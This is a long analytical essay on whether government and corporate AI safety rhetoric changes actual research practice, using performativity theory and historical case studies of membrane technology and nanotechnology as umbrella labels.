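# How official and corporate rhetoric about AI safety shapes research practice

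## Rhetoric, research practice and how one might change the other

Since 2023 governments and AI companies have several times changed how they talk about AI safety. On 14 February 2025 the British technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed the government's AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and said that its work "won't change". The technology news site eWeek quoted him alongside the press release, in which the government said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. When the institute was founded in November 2023, its aim was to explore all the risks of AI, including social harms such as bias. Kyle's assurance and the press release could both be true if the institute had done little work on bias before it was renamed. Finding out requires looking at what its researchers were doing, which the speeches don't show.

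Some AI safety researchers test whether a model can help someone build a weapon or break into a computer network. Others work on alignment, which means trying to make models pursue what their developers intend, or on interpretability, which means examining the inside of a trained network to learn how it reaches its answers. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind employ many of these researchers. Universities and non-profit groups employ others, often with money from philanthropic funders such as Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until 2025. Governments pay for their own testing institutes and for some academic grants.

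People disagree about which work counts as AI safety research. O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) argue in *What are AI researchers worried about?* that "AI safety" has put existential and speculative risks ahead of harms that are more immediate and fall unequally on different people. In mid-2024 they asked AI researchers to name the one thing that worried them most. Only 3% named existential risk, compared with 11% for malicious use, 10% for misuse and 9% for misinformation. These figures have limited bearing on the dispute because the 4,260 respondents, out of 99,516 people invited, had published AI papers of all kinds, and their worries don't show what safety researchers work on. The boundary still affects any measure of how much safety research is done. An institute that gives up work on bias has cut its safety research only if bias is counted as part of the field.

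### What counts as rhetoric and what counts as practice

Safety rhetoric means the public statements, names, pledges and instructions about AI safety that governments and companies issue. Examples include a minister's speech, a line in a call for grant applications, and a safety framework, which is a company's published rules on which tests and safeguards its most capable models need at given levels of risk. The term is not pejorative here. It covers both sincere and insincere statements, because sincerity is hard to judge from outside and an insincere instruction can still change how a budget is spent.

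Research practice is what people actually do, and outsiders can observe it through money, staff, computing power, and the topics and methods of the work. All of these measures are imperfect. A budget line can keep its title while managers spend the money on something else. Hiring and departures are harder to disguise, but they lag behind decisions by months. Experiments on large models need scarce, expensive chips, and a safety team without them can do little. However, companies seldom publish how they divide chips between teams.

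Topics are the easiest to collect, since anyone can read the papers, but they are also the easiest to misread because of relabelling, which means describing existing work in new words without changing the work. A researcher who adds "safety" to a title or abstract changes the record of what the field studies, while the experiment stays the same. Researchers are more tempted to relabel their work when funders adopt an umbrella term, a broad label such as "nanotechnology" that gathers separate lines of work into one fundable field.

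### Words that do things

The idea that words can act on the world as well as describe it goes back to a 1956 BBC radio talk by the Oxford philosopher J. L. Austin. He used the term "performative" for utterances that are neither true nor false because the speaker is doing something in making them. MacKenzie and Bamford's *Counterperformativity* recalls his example of a wedding, where a person who says "I do" is getting married, not reporting on a marriage. Performative utterances can fail, however. "I do" works only if both partners are legally free to marry and an authorised person conducts the ceremony by the rules.

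Austin later gave up the sharp distinction between performing and stating. Ortmann explains in *But what is 'Performativity of Science'?* that stating a fact is also doing something, such as warning or reassuring. Austin then distinguished what a speaker does *in* saying something from what the speaker brings about *by* saying it. Saying "I bet you sixpence" is, by convention, making a bet. The other person may also take offence, which would be a further effect of saying it.

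The same distinction applies to official language about AI. A minister with the authority to rename an institute does so by announcing the new name, and a company makes a pledge by publishing it. Whether anyone in a laboratory then works differently is a causal question. Mäki (2013), in *Performativity*, drew this distinction against sociologists who had stretched Austin's term to cover the influence of economic theories on markets. Saying "I promise" constitutes the promise, whereas a theory influences a market only through people who learn it, come to believe it, persuade others and act on it. Mäki wanted to reserve "performativity" for cases like the promise. The wider sense has stuck nonetheless, and it refers to a statement's capacity to help bring about what it describes. Mäki's objection is still useful, because it implies that anyone who says that words changed research should be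 able to name the people and steps in between.

The wider sense owes much to the sociologist Donald MacKenzie, who studied what happened when traders took up the models of financial economists. His *An Engine, Not a Camera* (2006) distinguishes four possibilities. A forecast that a bank will run out of cash can illustrate all four. If the bank's managers quote the forecast in meetings but do what they would have done anyway, they have merely used it ("generic" performativity). If they cut back their lending because of it, its use has made a difference ("effective" performativity). If depositors read it and rush to withdraw their savings, their withdrawals make it true ("Barnesian" performativity, after the sociologist Barry Barnes). If the central bank reads it and lends the bank enough to survive, the loan makes it false (counterperformativity).

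MacKenzie's own examples are less clear-cut. The US government's auctions of radio spectrum became famous as an application of game theory, the mathematics of strategic choice. But two historians of economics, Philip Mirowski and Edward Nik-Khah, in effect suggested that the theory made little difference to the outcome. MacKenzie calls such a case an "empty gloss".

The best-known candidate for a model that became true because people used it is the theory of option prices that Fischer Black, Myron Scholes and Robert C. Merton published in 1973. An option gives its holder the right, but not the obligation, to buy or sell an asset at a set price. Traders adopted the theory, and for some years market prices moved closer to its predictions. MacKenzie does not think every formula would have had this effect. If Black and Scholes had made an algebraic mistake and doubled the correct price, their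 authority might still have led traders to use the result, but those traders would have lost money and dropped it.

MacKenzie and Bamford use the stock market crash of 19 October 1987 as an example of a model undermining itself. Large investors had been using option theory to calculate how much to sell as prices fell, to limit their losses. The theory assumes that prices move smoothly, but when many investors sold by the same method at once, they added to a fall so abrupt that the assumption failed. The Dow Jones index lost 22.6% that day.

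Ortmann finds a weakness in this scheme. Traders are part of the market, so when they switch to a new model they have already changed the market a little, which makes it hard to separate mere use of a model from a real difference. Research has the same problem, since a scientist who writes "safety" into a grant application has, in a sense, already behaved differently. Looking at the four observable parts of practice can avoid this problem, because new wording in an application then counts as a change in practice only once money, staff, computing power or topics change too.

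MacKenzie argues that a model built into procedures and equipment can affect even people who doubt it or have never heard of it, whereas the influence of a model that exists only in people's beliefs is more precarious. By that reasoning, a safety pledge should matter more when it has become a required step before a product launch than when it is made in a speech. *The modes of performativity* (Unal, Polillo and colleagues, 2025) reviews a literature of 6,741 publications and describes further conditions for success, including the credibility of the description, the legitimacy of its proponents and the receptiveness of those it is meant to affect. An instruction from a ministry that also sets an agency's budget meets these conditions more easily than a declaration at a summit.

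### Expectations as a force in research

Most talk about AI safety concerns things that have not happened yet, so it falls within the sociology of expectations, which studies how statements about a technology's future steer present decisions about it. Scholars in this field founded an Expectations Network in 2002, and *The sociology of expectations in science and technology* (Borup, Brown and colleagues, 2006), a journal editorial, introduced the subject. The field's central claim is that expectations are performative in the wider sense. According to a founding article quoted in *Promises, promises, promises* (Nerlich, 2017), expectations attract investors, regulators and other allies, define roles, and build "mutually binding obligations and agendas". Harro van Lente, who helped develop the idea, traced with Arie Rip how the label "membrane technology" grew into a research field.

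Nerlich also points out that "promise" has two meanings that are easy to confuse. A person who promises to feed the cat takes on an obligation, but a technology that "shows promise" obliges nobody. Safety rhetoric contains both kinds. A company can break a pledge to test its models before release, while a forecast that AI will transform medicine or threaten humanity can only turn out right or wrong, often long after the money is spent.

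Brown and Michael (2003), in *A Sociology of Expectations*, proposed that researchers study how people use expectations about the future to gather resources and coordinate work in the present, rather than try to predict the future themselves. Their case was xenotransplantation, the transplanting of animal organs and tissues into people. In the early 1990s genetic modification seemed about to solve the problem of rejection, and one British company expected clinical trials in 1996. By the time Brown and Michael interviewed surgeons, researchers and officials, these hopes had faded, and the interviewees could describe their effects. The field had attracted money, partly because a drug company saw a market for medicines that suppress the immune system. A regulator recalled that the official committee had a transplant surgeon and no neurologists, because everyone had wrongly expected whole organs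 to come first.

Brown and Michael draw cautious conclusions from this. They insist that a description of the future must be kept separate from its effects, and the history of technology includes many confident forecasts that failed because of biology, doctors or the public. Their evidence is also retrospective, and people have reasons to remember a failed enthusiasm as someone else's.

MacKenzie described a "certainty trough", in which the people who produce knowledge are uncertain about it because they know what can go wrong in the laboratory, the people who use it are more confident, and outsiders or opponents are doubtful. Brown and Michael later saw something similar in their interviews when they asked whether stem cells, then the new hope, would disappoint in the same way. A biotechnology researcher predicted "the same brick walls", while a kidney surgeon, further from stem cell work,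 expected fewer obstacles. This was a small set of interviews, and Brown and Michael also note that scientists who are cautious as researchers speak with confidence when they seek investment, so one person can occupy both positions.

O'Donovan and colleagues apply the idea to AI and conclude that one should be sceptical of risk assessments from people with political or financial stakes. Their survey cannot test the pattern, because it compares researchers with the general public and leaves out the ministers, executives and investors who would be in the confident middle. Still, much safety rhetoric comes from those people, and a firm statement about what AI will do, or about how safe a company's models are, may be firm partly because the speaker is far from the experiments.

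### Four relations between words and work

When official language and research change at about the same time, there are four ways the two might be connected.

The rhetoric may have changed the research. For example, a ministry tells an agency to drop a subject, managers cancel the projects, and staff move or leave. This explanation holds only if the rhetoric came first and could affect the laboratory through some channel, such as a budget, a hiring decision or a grant condition. The membership of the xenotransplantation committee is a modest example of such a channel.

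The work may also have changed first and the rhetoric followed. The British government explained the new name this way. In a letter to the chair of a parliamentary committee, Kyle (2025) wrote that the name "better reflects the Institute's focus" on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons and cyber-attacks. Dates give only limited help in separating this account from the previous one, because managers often know of an announcement weeks ahead and can start to move people before it is public.

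An outside event may change both rhetoric and research. If a new model turns out to be very good at hacking, ministers will talk more about security and researchers will study it more, even if neither group is following the other. The options case has the same weakness. The first modern options exchange opened in Chicago in 1973, the year the theory appeared, and some economists attribute the change in prices to the easier trading the exchange allowed. The Economic History Society's *Did efficient options pricing lead or follow the development of the Black-Scholes-Merton* describes how David Chambers and Rasheed Saleuddin studied a commodity options market from between the world wars, when traders had no such theory to copy. If prices there already fitted the theory, it was not needed to produce the fit. When no such historical test is available, researchers often use difference-in-differences,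 which compares the change in a group affected by an announcement with the change over the same period in a similar unaffected group.

Finally, rhetoric may change how research is described but not how it is done. This can happen through relabelling or through decoupling, in which an organisation adopts a public policy without changing its internal practice. The sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan set out the idea of decoupling in 1977. Organisations adopt the policies that governments, investors and the public expect because they need their approval, but other pressures, such as deadlines and costs, shape the daily work. Where the two conflict, managers can satisfy both by keeping the policy on paper and inspecting the work lightly. For example, a company might publish a rule that safety staff must approve each new model, then give those staff four days and no power to delay a launch.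 This need not involve dishonesty, since the people who wrote the rule may have meant it.

Decoupling rhetoric from practice can also protect work. An agency whose new political leaders dislike the word "safety" may drop it from every document and carry on with the same tests. The gap between policy and practice is also not always permanent. A company that adopts a policy for show may still hire someone to administer it, and that person then has a job, a budget and a reason to ask why colleagues are ignoring the rules. An observer may therefore judge the same pledge differently after three years than after three months.

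## Membrane technology: how a policy label became a research field

The most detailed study of a label changing research concerns membranes, thin barriers that let some substances through more easily than others. In *The Rise of Membrane Technology* (1998), Harro van Lente and Arie Rip argue that before the late 1970s there was no "membrane technology", only several separate techniques that used membranes. Although no scientific breakthrough had united these techniques, researchers and officials began to describe them as one promising technology. The journals and programmes that turned them into a single field came afterwards.

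### Before the label

The techniques work on different principles. In dialysis, waste products pass from a patient's blood through a membrane into a salt solution. Microfiltration is a kind of sieving, in which liquid flows through tiny pores and bacteria stay behind. Reverse osmosis, which uses pressure to separate fresh water from seawater, needs a membrane so dense that it has no fixed pores. Water dissolves in the material and moves across it much more readily than salt does.

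Their sponsors also wanted different things. At the end of the Second World War, the US Army paid for research on membrane filters for testing whether water was safe in Germany and elsewhere, where supplies had broken down. The Office of Saline Water, part of the US Department of the Interior, later paid for research on desalination. Medical researchers developed the artificial kidney independently of both. The engineer Richard Baker, who entered the field as a graduate student in 1963, recalls in *Membrane Technology and Applications* (2012) that the passage of substances through membranes was then a minor part of materials science. "What is now called membrane technology did not exist," he writes.

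### From promise to requirement

Van Lente and Rip start from a change in how governments justified research spending. In the 1970s, funding agencies began setting up programmes for "strategic" science. The policy researchers John Irvine and Ben Martin defined this in 1984 as basic research that sponsors expect to produce a broad base of knowledge, likely to help solve current or future practical problems. *Umbrella Terms as Mediators in the Governance of emerging Science and Technology* (Rip and Voß, 2013) uses the same definition. Applicants for strategic funding have to promise that their research will eventually be useful, because it is too basic to offer a finished product and curiosity alone is not enough. The funding category gives officials a reason to accept that promise.

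A broad term lets researchers make larger promises. A chemist who had improved a filter for one factory could promise a better filter, but as a member of a field called membrane technology could also point to drinking water from the sea, cleaner factories and artificial organs, because other people were pursuing these under the same name. Officials could also use the name to tell ministers that one budget line served several public needs. Rip and Voß say that supply and demand "clinch" when researchers' offers and officials' wishes meet under one term, and that observers can identify such a moment only in retrospect.

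Once some people use the term "membrane technology", others have to decide where they stand. Van Lente and Rip call this mutual positioning. A dialysis researcher can join the new field, claim a place at its centre or stay out, but those who stay out may miss out on funding if grants are going to membranes. A company or a government faces a similar choice when its competitors take up the term. None of them has to believe the promise. Even a sceptical professor has a reason to act on it if colleagues and funders are expected to do so. Rhetoric can therefore affect research even when many researchers doubt it.

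As more groups take positions, they work out a shared agenda. *Membrane separation systems*, the US Department of Energy's 1990 assessment of research needs, contains a late example. The topics it emphasised most included gas separation, microfiltration, an oxidant-resistant reverse osmosis membrane and a clog-resistant filter. These have different uses and partly different physics, but the department treated them as the needs of a single field.

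Such an agenda turns promises into requirements. If a field has promised a membrane that oxidants won't damage, its members are expected to produce one, and a group that ignores the problem may have to explain why. Van Lente made this his central claim in *Promising technology* (1993), the doctoral thesis behind the membrane study. The requirement also protects projects, because a manager who wants to cancel one must argue against a goal that the whole field has accepted.

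The process can repeat itself. *The Future as Practice* (Alvial-Palavicino, 2015) describes a "promise-requirement cycle", in which trying to meet one requirement leads to further promises. Moore's law, the expectation that computing power will keep rising while its cost falls, is an extreme case. An association of chip companies and researchers issued regular forecasts, and firms that depended on one another planned around them. The forecast held partly because the industry organised itself to meet it. Membrane researchers had no comparable timetable, so the effect of their promises was looser and is harder to trace.

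Van Lente and Rip describe expectations as "prospective structures to be filled by agency", meaning that people act as though a field already exists and so create its parts. The *Journal of Membrane Science* appeared in 1976. In 1981 the Japanese government designated membranes as a technology for state support. The European Community included them in BRITE, its industrial research programme, which began in 1985. Van Lente and Rip also use later material from the Netherlands, where the government supported membrane research to encourage industrial innovation.

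Harry Lonsdale, the journal's editor, was one of the people who did this work. In 1982 he published a history of about a hundred pages in the journal, *The growth of membrane technology*. According to the membrane engineer Tony Fane's summary in *Membrane Separations*, it goes back to 1748, when a French clergyman observed osmosis through a pig's bladder. This gave the new field a past of more than two centuries. Lonsdale was also advising the field's potential funders. In the same year his company delivered a report, *Membrane Separation Technology in the 1980s*, to a NASA laboratory, with money from NASA and the Department of Energy.

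The journal came five years before the Japanese designation and nine years before BRITE, so researchers were already using the label when these governments adopted it. Officials therefore did not simply invent a field that researchers then moved into, although the earlier growth of strategic funding may have encouraged researchers to use the label.

### What the publication count can show

Van Lente and Rip support their account with a count of entries in *Chemical Abstracts*, a service that indexes the world's chemistry literature. Between 1967–71 and 1982–86, entries on membranes rose by 330%, while entries on other topics rose by 77%.

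Chemists were publishing more on almost everything, but the comparison with other topics shows that the growth of chemistry alone does not explain the rise in membrane papers. It also shows a change in the published record, which recollections or speeches could not establish.

However, the count cannot separate new work from relabelling, since a chemist could start calling the same desalination experiments membrane research. Rip and Voß write that researchers who follow the policy agenda adjust the content of their proposals, "and definitely" the terminology. A better test would count papers by the technique they used, regardless of how they named the field. If the numbers of papers on reverse osmosis, dialysis and gas separation rose together after the label spread, relabelling would be a weaker explanation.

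The timing of the growth is also unclear, because the two periods are fifteen years apart and the first ended before the journal existed. Some of the growth could have come in the early 1970s, when the techniques were still separate by van Lente and Rip's own account. A yearly series would show whether growth sped up after 1976 or 1981, but faster growth would not identify the cause, because the technology was improving too.

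### The engineers' explanation

Engineers give more credit to inventions. Baker describes as the "seminal discovery" a membrane that Sidney Loeb and Srinivasa Sourirajan developed in the early 1960s. It had an extremely thin selective layer on a thicker, porous support, so it was strong but let water through quickly. Baker says water passed through it ten times as fast as through any earlier membrane, while Fane puts the improvement at about a hundredfold. Both say it made reverse osmosis a practical way to desalinate water, and Fane calls it "arguably the key event" in starting academic and commercial interest in the subject.

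The invention also helped engineers outside desalination make better filters for proteins and other large molecules, and almost all commercial membrane processes now use a similar layered structure. By the time the label spread, some of the techniques it covered had an important piece of engineering in common. This makes the grouping look less arbitrary, though it doesn't explain why a field formed more than a decade later.

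Other inventions fit the dates better. John Cadotte patented an improved reverse osmosis membrane in 1977. Around the same time, Henis and Tripodi found that a thin coating of silicone rubber could seal the flaws in a gas separation membrane, and the chemical company Monsanto introduced a commercial gas separator in 1980. A government that turned to membranes in 1981 may have been responding to these advances as well as to the researchers' promises. If so, these outside events would have changed both the rhetoric and the research.

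The Office of Saline Water funded work on reverse osmosis and on electrodialysis, which uses an electric current to remove salt, long before anyone needed the umbrella term "membrane technology". The promise of cheap fresh water was enough to justify the funding. This supports the general idea that promises attract funding, but it also means that the term itself explains less of it.

Sales figures also limit how much can be credited to the label. According to Lonsdale's estimates, which Fane repeats, the market for membranes was worth about $10 million a year in 1950 and about $1.5 billion in 1981, in 2008 dollars. Fane thought it probably exceeded $6 billion by 2008. Most of the proportional growth came before the Japanese and European programmes had started. Van Lente and Rip, though, were explaining a research field, which need not grow with the market. The label gave researchers common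 journals and programmes, but it did not unify the industry. Baker wrote in 2012 that the industry was still "very fragmented", with six main industrial branches and three medical ones, and that few companies worked in more than one.

The membrane uses that succeeded were often not the ones that forecasters and funders had emphasised. In his forecast from the early 1980s, Lonsdale picked out techniques including pervaporation, in which part of a liquid passes through a membrane and leaves as vapour, and liquid membranes, which use a chemical carrier to take one substance across. Pervaporation was still among the topics the Department of Energy emphasised most in 1990. Twenty years later its sales were no more than $20 million a year, and liquid membranes had no commercial use. Lonsdale did not forecast the wide use of membranes to treat ordinary municipal water, which became one of the fastest-growing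 parts of the business from the 1990s, after regulators tightened water standards and engineers found a cheaper way to keep the membranes clean.

Researchers therefore spent decades on goals that did not pay off commercially. This is what one would expect if promises had become requirements, but it doesn't prove that they had, because the techniques were also scientifically interesting. Baker attributes the long interest in liquid membranes to their ability to separate substances far more selectively than other methods, which could have kept chemists working on them without pressure from an agenda.

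### One field that succeeded

The study's largest weakness is that it follows only one field, which succeeded. If other labels went through the same steps and then disappeared, those steps are not enough to create a field. Alvial-Palavicino observes that most expectations do not come true and that scholars can trace their effects only in hindsight. Anyone who works backwards from an established field will find promises near its beginning, but forgotten fields might have begun with equally confident promises.

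Van Lente's thesis used one case at each of three levels to reveal the mechanisms by which expectations protect some activities and demand others. The smallest was a research project at the chemical company AKZO, where expectations shaped the agenda and shielded the project. Membranes were the middle case, and the international race to develop high-definition television was the largest. This is a reasonable design for finding out how a process works, since its steps are visible only when followed closely. It cannot show how often the process succeeds, or whether membrane research would have grown as fast without the label.

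Rip and Voß supply part of the missing comparison by setting "nanotechnology", a later umbrella term that governments had firmly adopted, beside "sustainability research", which was only partly established by 2013. Supporters of sustainability research had taken many of the same steps. A group of scholars announced a new "sustainability science" in 2001, a journal of that name followed in 2006, and research centres opened in Japan, Sweden and Germany. But the term had to compete with "global change research" and "earth system science", and no single funding decision settled which would prevail.

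One reason is that a government that funds an industrial technology can hope its own companies will benefit. Sustainability research benefits the whole world, so each government has some reason to leave the cost to others. The comparison suggests that promises and journals establish a label only if a major funder also has a reason to commit to it. Two cases are weak evidence for this, particularly since sustainability research had not failed and its supporters were still making progress.

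Relabelling affects this comparison as well. Rip and Voß describe a "grey zone" between dedicated sustainability research and existing work that scientists renamed only to qualify for funding, but they do not estimate its size. They nevertheless expect a successful umbrella term that goes out of fashion to leave behind institutes, journals and training programmes, whose staff can carry on under another name.

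## Nanotechnology: who took the label and who changed their work

Nanotechnology became a much larger umbrella term than membrane technology. The evidence about relabelling is also better, because researchers have compared firms' use of the word with what those firms could make. In the 1980s the word's best-known advocate used it for molecular machines that nobody had built. By 2000 the US government was using it for almost any research on very small structures, including much chemistry and materials science that had been going on for years.

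### From molecular machines to a size range

The Japanese engineer Norio Taniguchi introduced the word "nanotechnology" in 1974 for machining surfaces with extreme precision. Eric Drexler, an engineer trained at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), gave it another meaning and made it famous. In 1977 he began to think about molecular machines that could build other molecular machines, as the machinery of living cells does. His book *Engines of Creation* (1986) predicted that such "assemblers" would make almost anything, atom by atom, and bring abundance and much longer lives. It also warned that if assemblers copied themselves out of control, they might consume the world's resources and leave a dead planet covered in "gray goo".

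In *Rage against Self-replicating Machines*, Granqvist and Laurila (2011) traced how this vision spread and what scientists did with it. They interviewed 16 people and read congressional hearings, news stories, items from the journal *Science* and 52 newsletters of the Foresight Institute, a non-profit that Drexler founded with his wife, Christine Peterson. Drexler's version dominated newspaper coverage from the late 1980s through most of the 1990s, often in reviews of science fiction novels.

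A rival definition appeared almost at once. In October 1987 Britain's National Physical Laboratory invited applications for nanotechnology funding, and defined nanotechnology as manufacture and measurement between 0.1 and 100 nanometres. A nanometre is a billionth of a metre, about the width of three to six atoms. US officials later settled on a range of roughly 1 to 100 nanometres.

Drexler's definition described a goal that no laboratory had reached, but the definition by size range covered things that many laboratories already made. In *Nanotech Challenges, Part I*, Schummer and Baird (2004) recalled that some fifteen years earlier, people would have called making new materials at this scale synthetic chemistry or materials science. By 2004, they wrote, almost all the natural and engineering sciences were taking part, some with up to 10% of their activity. A discipline could reach that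 share without starting many new experiments.

Physicists and chemists also had a financial reason to adopt the word. In the late 1990s Congress was doubling the budget of the National Institutes of Health, which pays for medical research, while funding for the physical sciences stagnated. A science lobbyist told Granqvist and Laurila that a national nanotechnology programme was a way to get politicians excited about physics, chemistry and engineering. Staff from several federal agencies had been meeting regularly since November 1996 to coordinate their plans, and in January 2000 President Clinton announced the National Nanotechnology Initiative.

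In his speech, Clinton borrowed from Drexler's version of the field's history. He quoted the physicist Richard Feynman, who had asked in a 1959 talk what would happen if people could arrange atoms one by one. The talk had been largely forgotten until Drexler presented it as the origin of his own idea. One physicist said in an interview that researchers seeking the initiative had engaged in hype "way beyond Drexler". The interviews took place in 2006, when participants knew how the campaign had ended, but hearings and newsletters from the time of the campaign support the general account.

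The National Science Foundation, which funds basic research at American universities, had long made this kind of argument. Gallo (2009), in *The Discursive and Operational Foundations of the National Nanotechnology Initiative*, traces this to the agency's weak position when Congress created it in 1950. Unlike the space agency or the Defense Department, it had no single practical mission, so its leaders had to persuade Congress that basic research would eventually bring health, prosperity and security. The first slogan on the initiative's website, "Leading to the Next Industrial Revolution", followed this pattern.

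Public funding then grew quickly. Granqvist and Laurila, citing the president's science advisers, say it rose tenfold between 2000 and 2005 in both the United States and the European Union. US budget figures show a smaller rise over those years, from about $270 million to about $1.2 billion. The American increase is tenfold only if measured from 1997, when federal agencies spent about $116 million. The growth was large either way, but it began before Clinton's announcement. The totals also include some relabelling. The initiative coordinated many agencies' programmes and had no single fund, so its budget could rise when an agency counted an existing programme towards it.

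### Firms that took the name

People in Drexler's circle noticed the change early. In 1990 the Foresight newsletter objected to the "broader, British meaning" of nanotechnology, and in March 1998 Peterson complained that "sexy terminology gets picked up by wannabes looking for funding". She expected her group to "keep migrating" to new terms, such as "molecular manufacturing". Peterson was competing for the same label and funding, so her complaint is weak evidence of what other people's laboratories were doing.

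In her doctoral research, Jennifer Woolley found 1,682 firms in five nanotechnology directories, but only 298 of them, or about 18%, had nanotechnology capabilities. The figure appears in *Hedging Your Bets* (Granqvist, Grodal and Woolley, 2013), a later study that she co-authored. A directory listing was therefore a very poor guide to the technology inside a firm. The other 1,384 firms had not necessarily relabelled themselves, because directory compilers sometimes listed firms that didn't want to appear, and some executives had to ask them to remove the entry. *Nanomaterial and Nanotechnology Firms* (Carroll, Mullins and colleagues, 2016) identified 517 firms and still found the industry's boundaries unclear.

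Granqvist, Grodal and Woolley interviewed 59 executives at 51 firms between 2004 and 2006 to find out why they used the word "nanotechnology". They chose about a third of the firms at random from directories and found the rest through referrals. Most of the firms were start-ups, and about seven in ten were North American. The researchers used product descriptions, patents and annual reports to check whether each firm worked at 1 to 100 nanometres. By this test, 31 of the 51 firms had the capability.

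Just over a third of the executives claimed the label, for example by putting "nano" in the company's name or describing the company as a nanotechnology firm. A quarter disassociated themselves from it, and some turned down invitations to nanotechnology events. Almost 40% hedged, using the word with some audiences and avoiding it with others. One chief executive used her company's full name, which included "nano", when she wanted to create excitement, and only its initials when she wanted to seem closer to ordinary business.

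Among executives whose firms had nanotechnology capability, 46% claimed the label. Among those whose firms lacked it, 25% claimed the label and another 46% hedged. If the label had simply described technology, all of the first group and none of the second would have claimed it. The researchers used a chi-square test to check whether capability and use of the label were connected. The result was 2.56, below the 5.99 needed for significance at the usual 5% level, but a sample of 59 could easily miss a moderate connection. The data therefore support the researchers' conclusion that capability alone does not explain the use of the label, but they do not show that capability was irrelevant.

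In the interviews, executives discussed how vague the nanotechnology label was, whether they could use it credibly and what they would gain from it. One joked that the accepted definition covered everything "from love-making of elephants to ship building". The vagueness let firms without the capability hedge, but it worried some firms that had it, because they could not control how investors would interpret the word. Most executives thought the label helped them raise money. A vice-president who avoided it himself said that investors would read any business plan with "nano" in it, for fear of rejecting the next Intel. Others thought investors would take it as a sign that the company had no product to sell. *Great Expectations* (Grodal and Granqvist, 2014) found that emotional reactions to talk about the field also influenced who joined it.

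The clearest case of relabelling involved a firm that did have the capability. Its chief executive said that it had been making "these kinds of products for 50 years" and had called itself a materials company. After nanotechnology became a separate field, he began calling it a nanotechnology firm. The new name was accurate, but what the firm made had not changed. To detect relabelling, one therefore has to know what an organisation did before it took the label, as well as whether the label is accurate.

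Academic scientists face different pressures from these executives, who were promoting their companies to investors and customers. Other chemists usually review a university chemist's grant application, and they can judge better than a venture capitalist whether the work involves nanoscale structures. But under a definition based on size, many chemists could truthfully say that their work did involve them.

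### How the original goal dropped out

While firms and scientists were joining the field, molecular manufacturing, the goal that had made it famous, was losing support. In *How Does a Grand Challenge Become Displaced?*, Grodal and O'Mahony (2017) followed five communities from 1986 to 2005 to find out why the field fell short of that goal. They concluded that the methods advocates used to win broad support for it also helped to replace it with less ambitious goals. Earlier research on new fields had focused more on how people unite behind a goal than on how they pursue it afterwards.

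A companion study, *Field Expansion and Contraction* (Grodal 2018), describes how this happened. It found that futurists and government officials at first widened the field's boundaries to attract money and attention. The money then drew in scientists, entrepreneurs and service providers, some of whom stretched the definition further. This threatened the founding groups' identity and access to funds, so they tried to narrow the field again. Molecular manufacturing could lose ground even if the newcomers didn't oppose it, because a chemist who joins for a three-year grant needs a project that can produce results in that time, which self-copying machines could not.

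Granqvist and Laurila show that scientists first used Drexler's vision and then rejected it. The chemist Richard Smalley, who won a Nobel Prize in 1996 for the discovery of a football-shaped form of carbon, said that Drexler had inspired him to enter the field. He spoke at Foresight conferences in 1995 and 1997. In June 1999 he told Congress that nanotechnology would "revolutionize our industries and our lives", but in written testimony he dismissed the futurists' version as having no scientific basis.

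Once the initiative began, the association threatened it. In April 2000 Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, warned in *Wired* magazine that nanotechnology and other new technologies could wipe out humanity. Michael Crichton then published *Prey*, a best-selling novel in which a swarm of tiny machines escapes from a laboratory. Scientists had recently seen public opposition block genetically modified crops in Europe, and they feared the same reaction to nanotechnology. The biophysicist Steven Block said that researchers needed to "divorce" themselves from "the lunatic fringe".

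Smalley gave a technical argument for the break. He said an assembler would need several "fingers", because it would have to control both the atom it was placing and the atoms around it. The fingers would be made of atoms themselves, so they would be too fat to fit into the space, and the atom might stick to them. He and Drexler debated this in *Chemical & Engineering News* in December 2003.

By then the futurists were losing their place in policy as well. The Foresight Institute received no government money under the initiative. Peterson testified to Congress in April 2003, during the debate that preceded a law requiring the programme to consider societal concerns, but no futurists attended the initiative's large workshop on those concerns that December. In 2005 the institute played down self-copying machines and adopted a new mission, "to ensure the beneficial implementation of nanotechnology".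 Ometto, Lounsbury and Gehman (2023) argue in *Beyond the Hype* that the initiative's leaders, meanwhile, managed the hype by directing attention to mundane, rational activity.

The scientists were less successful with the public. They kept promising a revolution, and chemists used the word "self-replication" in their own technical senses, so people outside science struggled to tell the two versions of nanotechnology apart. Granqvist and Laurila conclude that researchers who borrow a popular idea to raise money cannot fully control what it means afterwards.

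A competing explanation for the fate of molecular manufacturing is that it was physically unworkable. If Smalley was right about that, researchers would have dropped the goal even if no newcomers had joined the field. The social history can explain how the futurists lost influence, but it cannot settle whether their machines would have worked. There was also little laboratory work to abandon. Drexler's supporters had set up an institute that gave small grants, but the programme they wanted existed mainly as a proposal.

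The goal did not disappear entirely. *Risks from atomically precise manufacturing* (2015), a review by the charity evaluator GiveWell, uses one of the terms that Drexler's supporters had moved to. It describes little explicit academic attention to the subject, but active research on technologies that might make it possible, such as building structures out of DNA. Some of the relevant work was therefore continuing without the original aim. In a comment published by the Foresight Institute, Jim Von Ehr, the head of Zyvex Labs, a company with ties to Drexler's circle, still hoped to get beyond "the nanotechnology of coatings and simple materials".

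### What the money paid for

A scientist who relabels a project to win a grant may still use the money to do new research. A chemist might describe an old line of research as nanotechnology, buy a better microscope with the grant and then study questions that the old equipment couldn't address.

The initiative's supporters intended changes of this kind. According to Physics Today's *The larger world of nano*, early proponents including Smalley expected it to affect the sciences as much as society. They hoped for new institutions that would remove barriers between disciplines, turn academic discoveries into products and train a more diverse workforce. Much of the money went into lasting facilities. The National Academies' *Triennial Review of the National Nanotechnology Initiative* (2016) describes governments around the world, beginning with the United States, investing in infrastructure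 as well as research.

The spread of the nanotechnology label was most visible in the growth of university centres. The United States had about a dozen nanotechnology research centres in 2000. Within a few years, Granqvist and Laurila report, almost every major university that taught natural sciences had organised its nanotechnology work into a programme or centre. Some of these were existing groups with a new name. But a centre has a director, a budget and often shared equipment, which can affect whom scientists work with and which experiments they can afford.

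It is harder to show that the centres changed how scientists thought about their work. During the early 2000s most researchers working at the nanoscale still described themselves as members of their original disciplines. Irish policy makers, who promoted nanotechnology from the late 1990s, reorganised the physical setting of research to some extent, but research teams largely kept the outlook of their established fields. Granqvist and Laurila report that most researchers in the United States found the term "nanotechnology" too broad to be useful. One physicist told them that it was "so broad that failure is not an option", and that asking about its prospects was like asking whether chemistry would see breakthroughs in the next decade.

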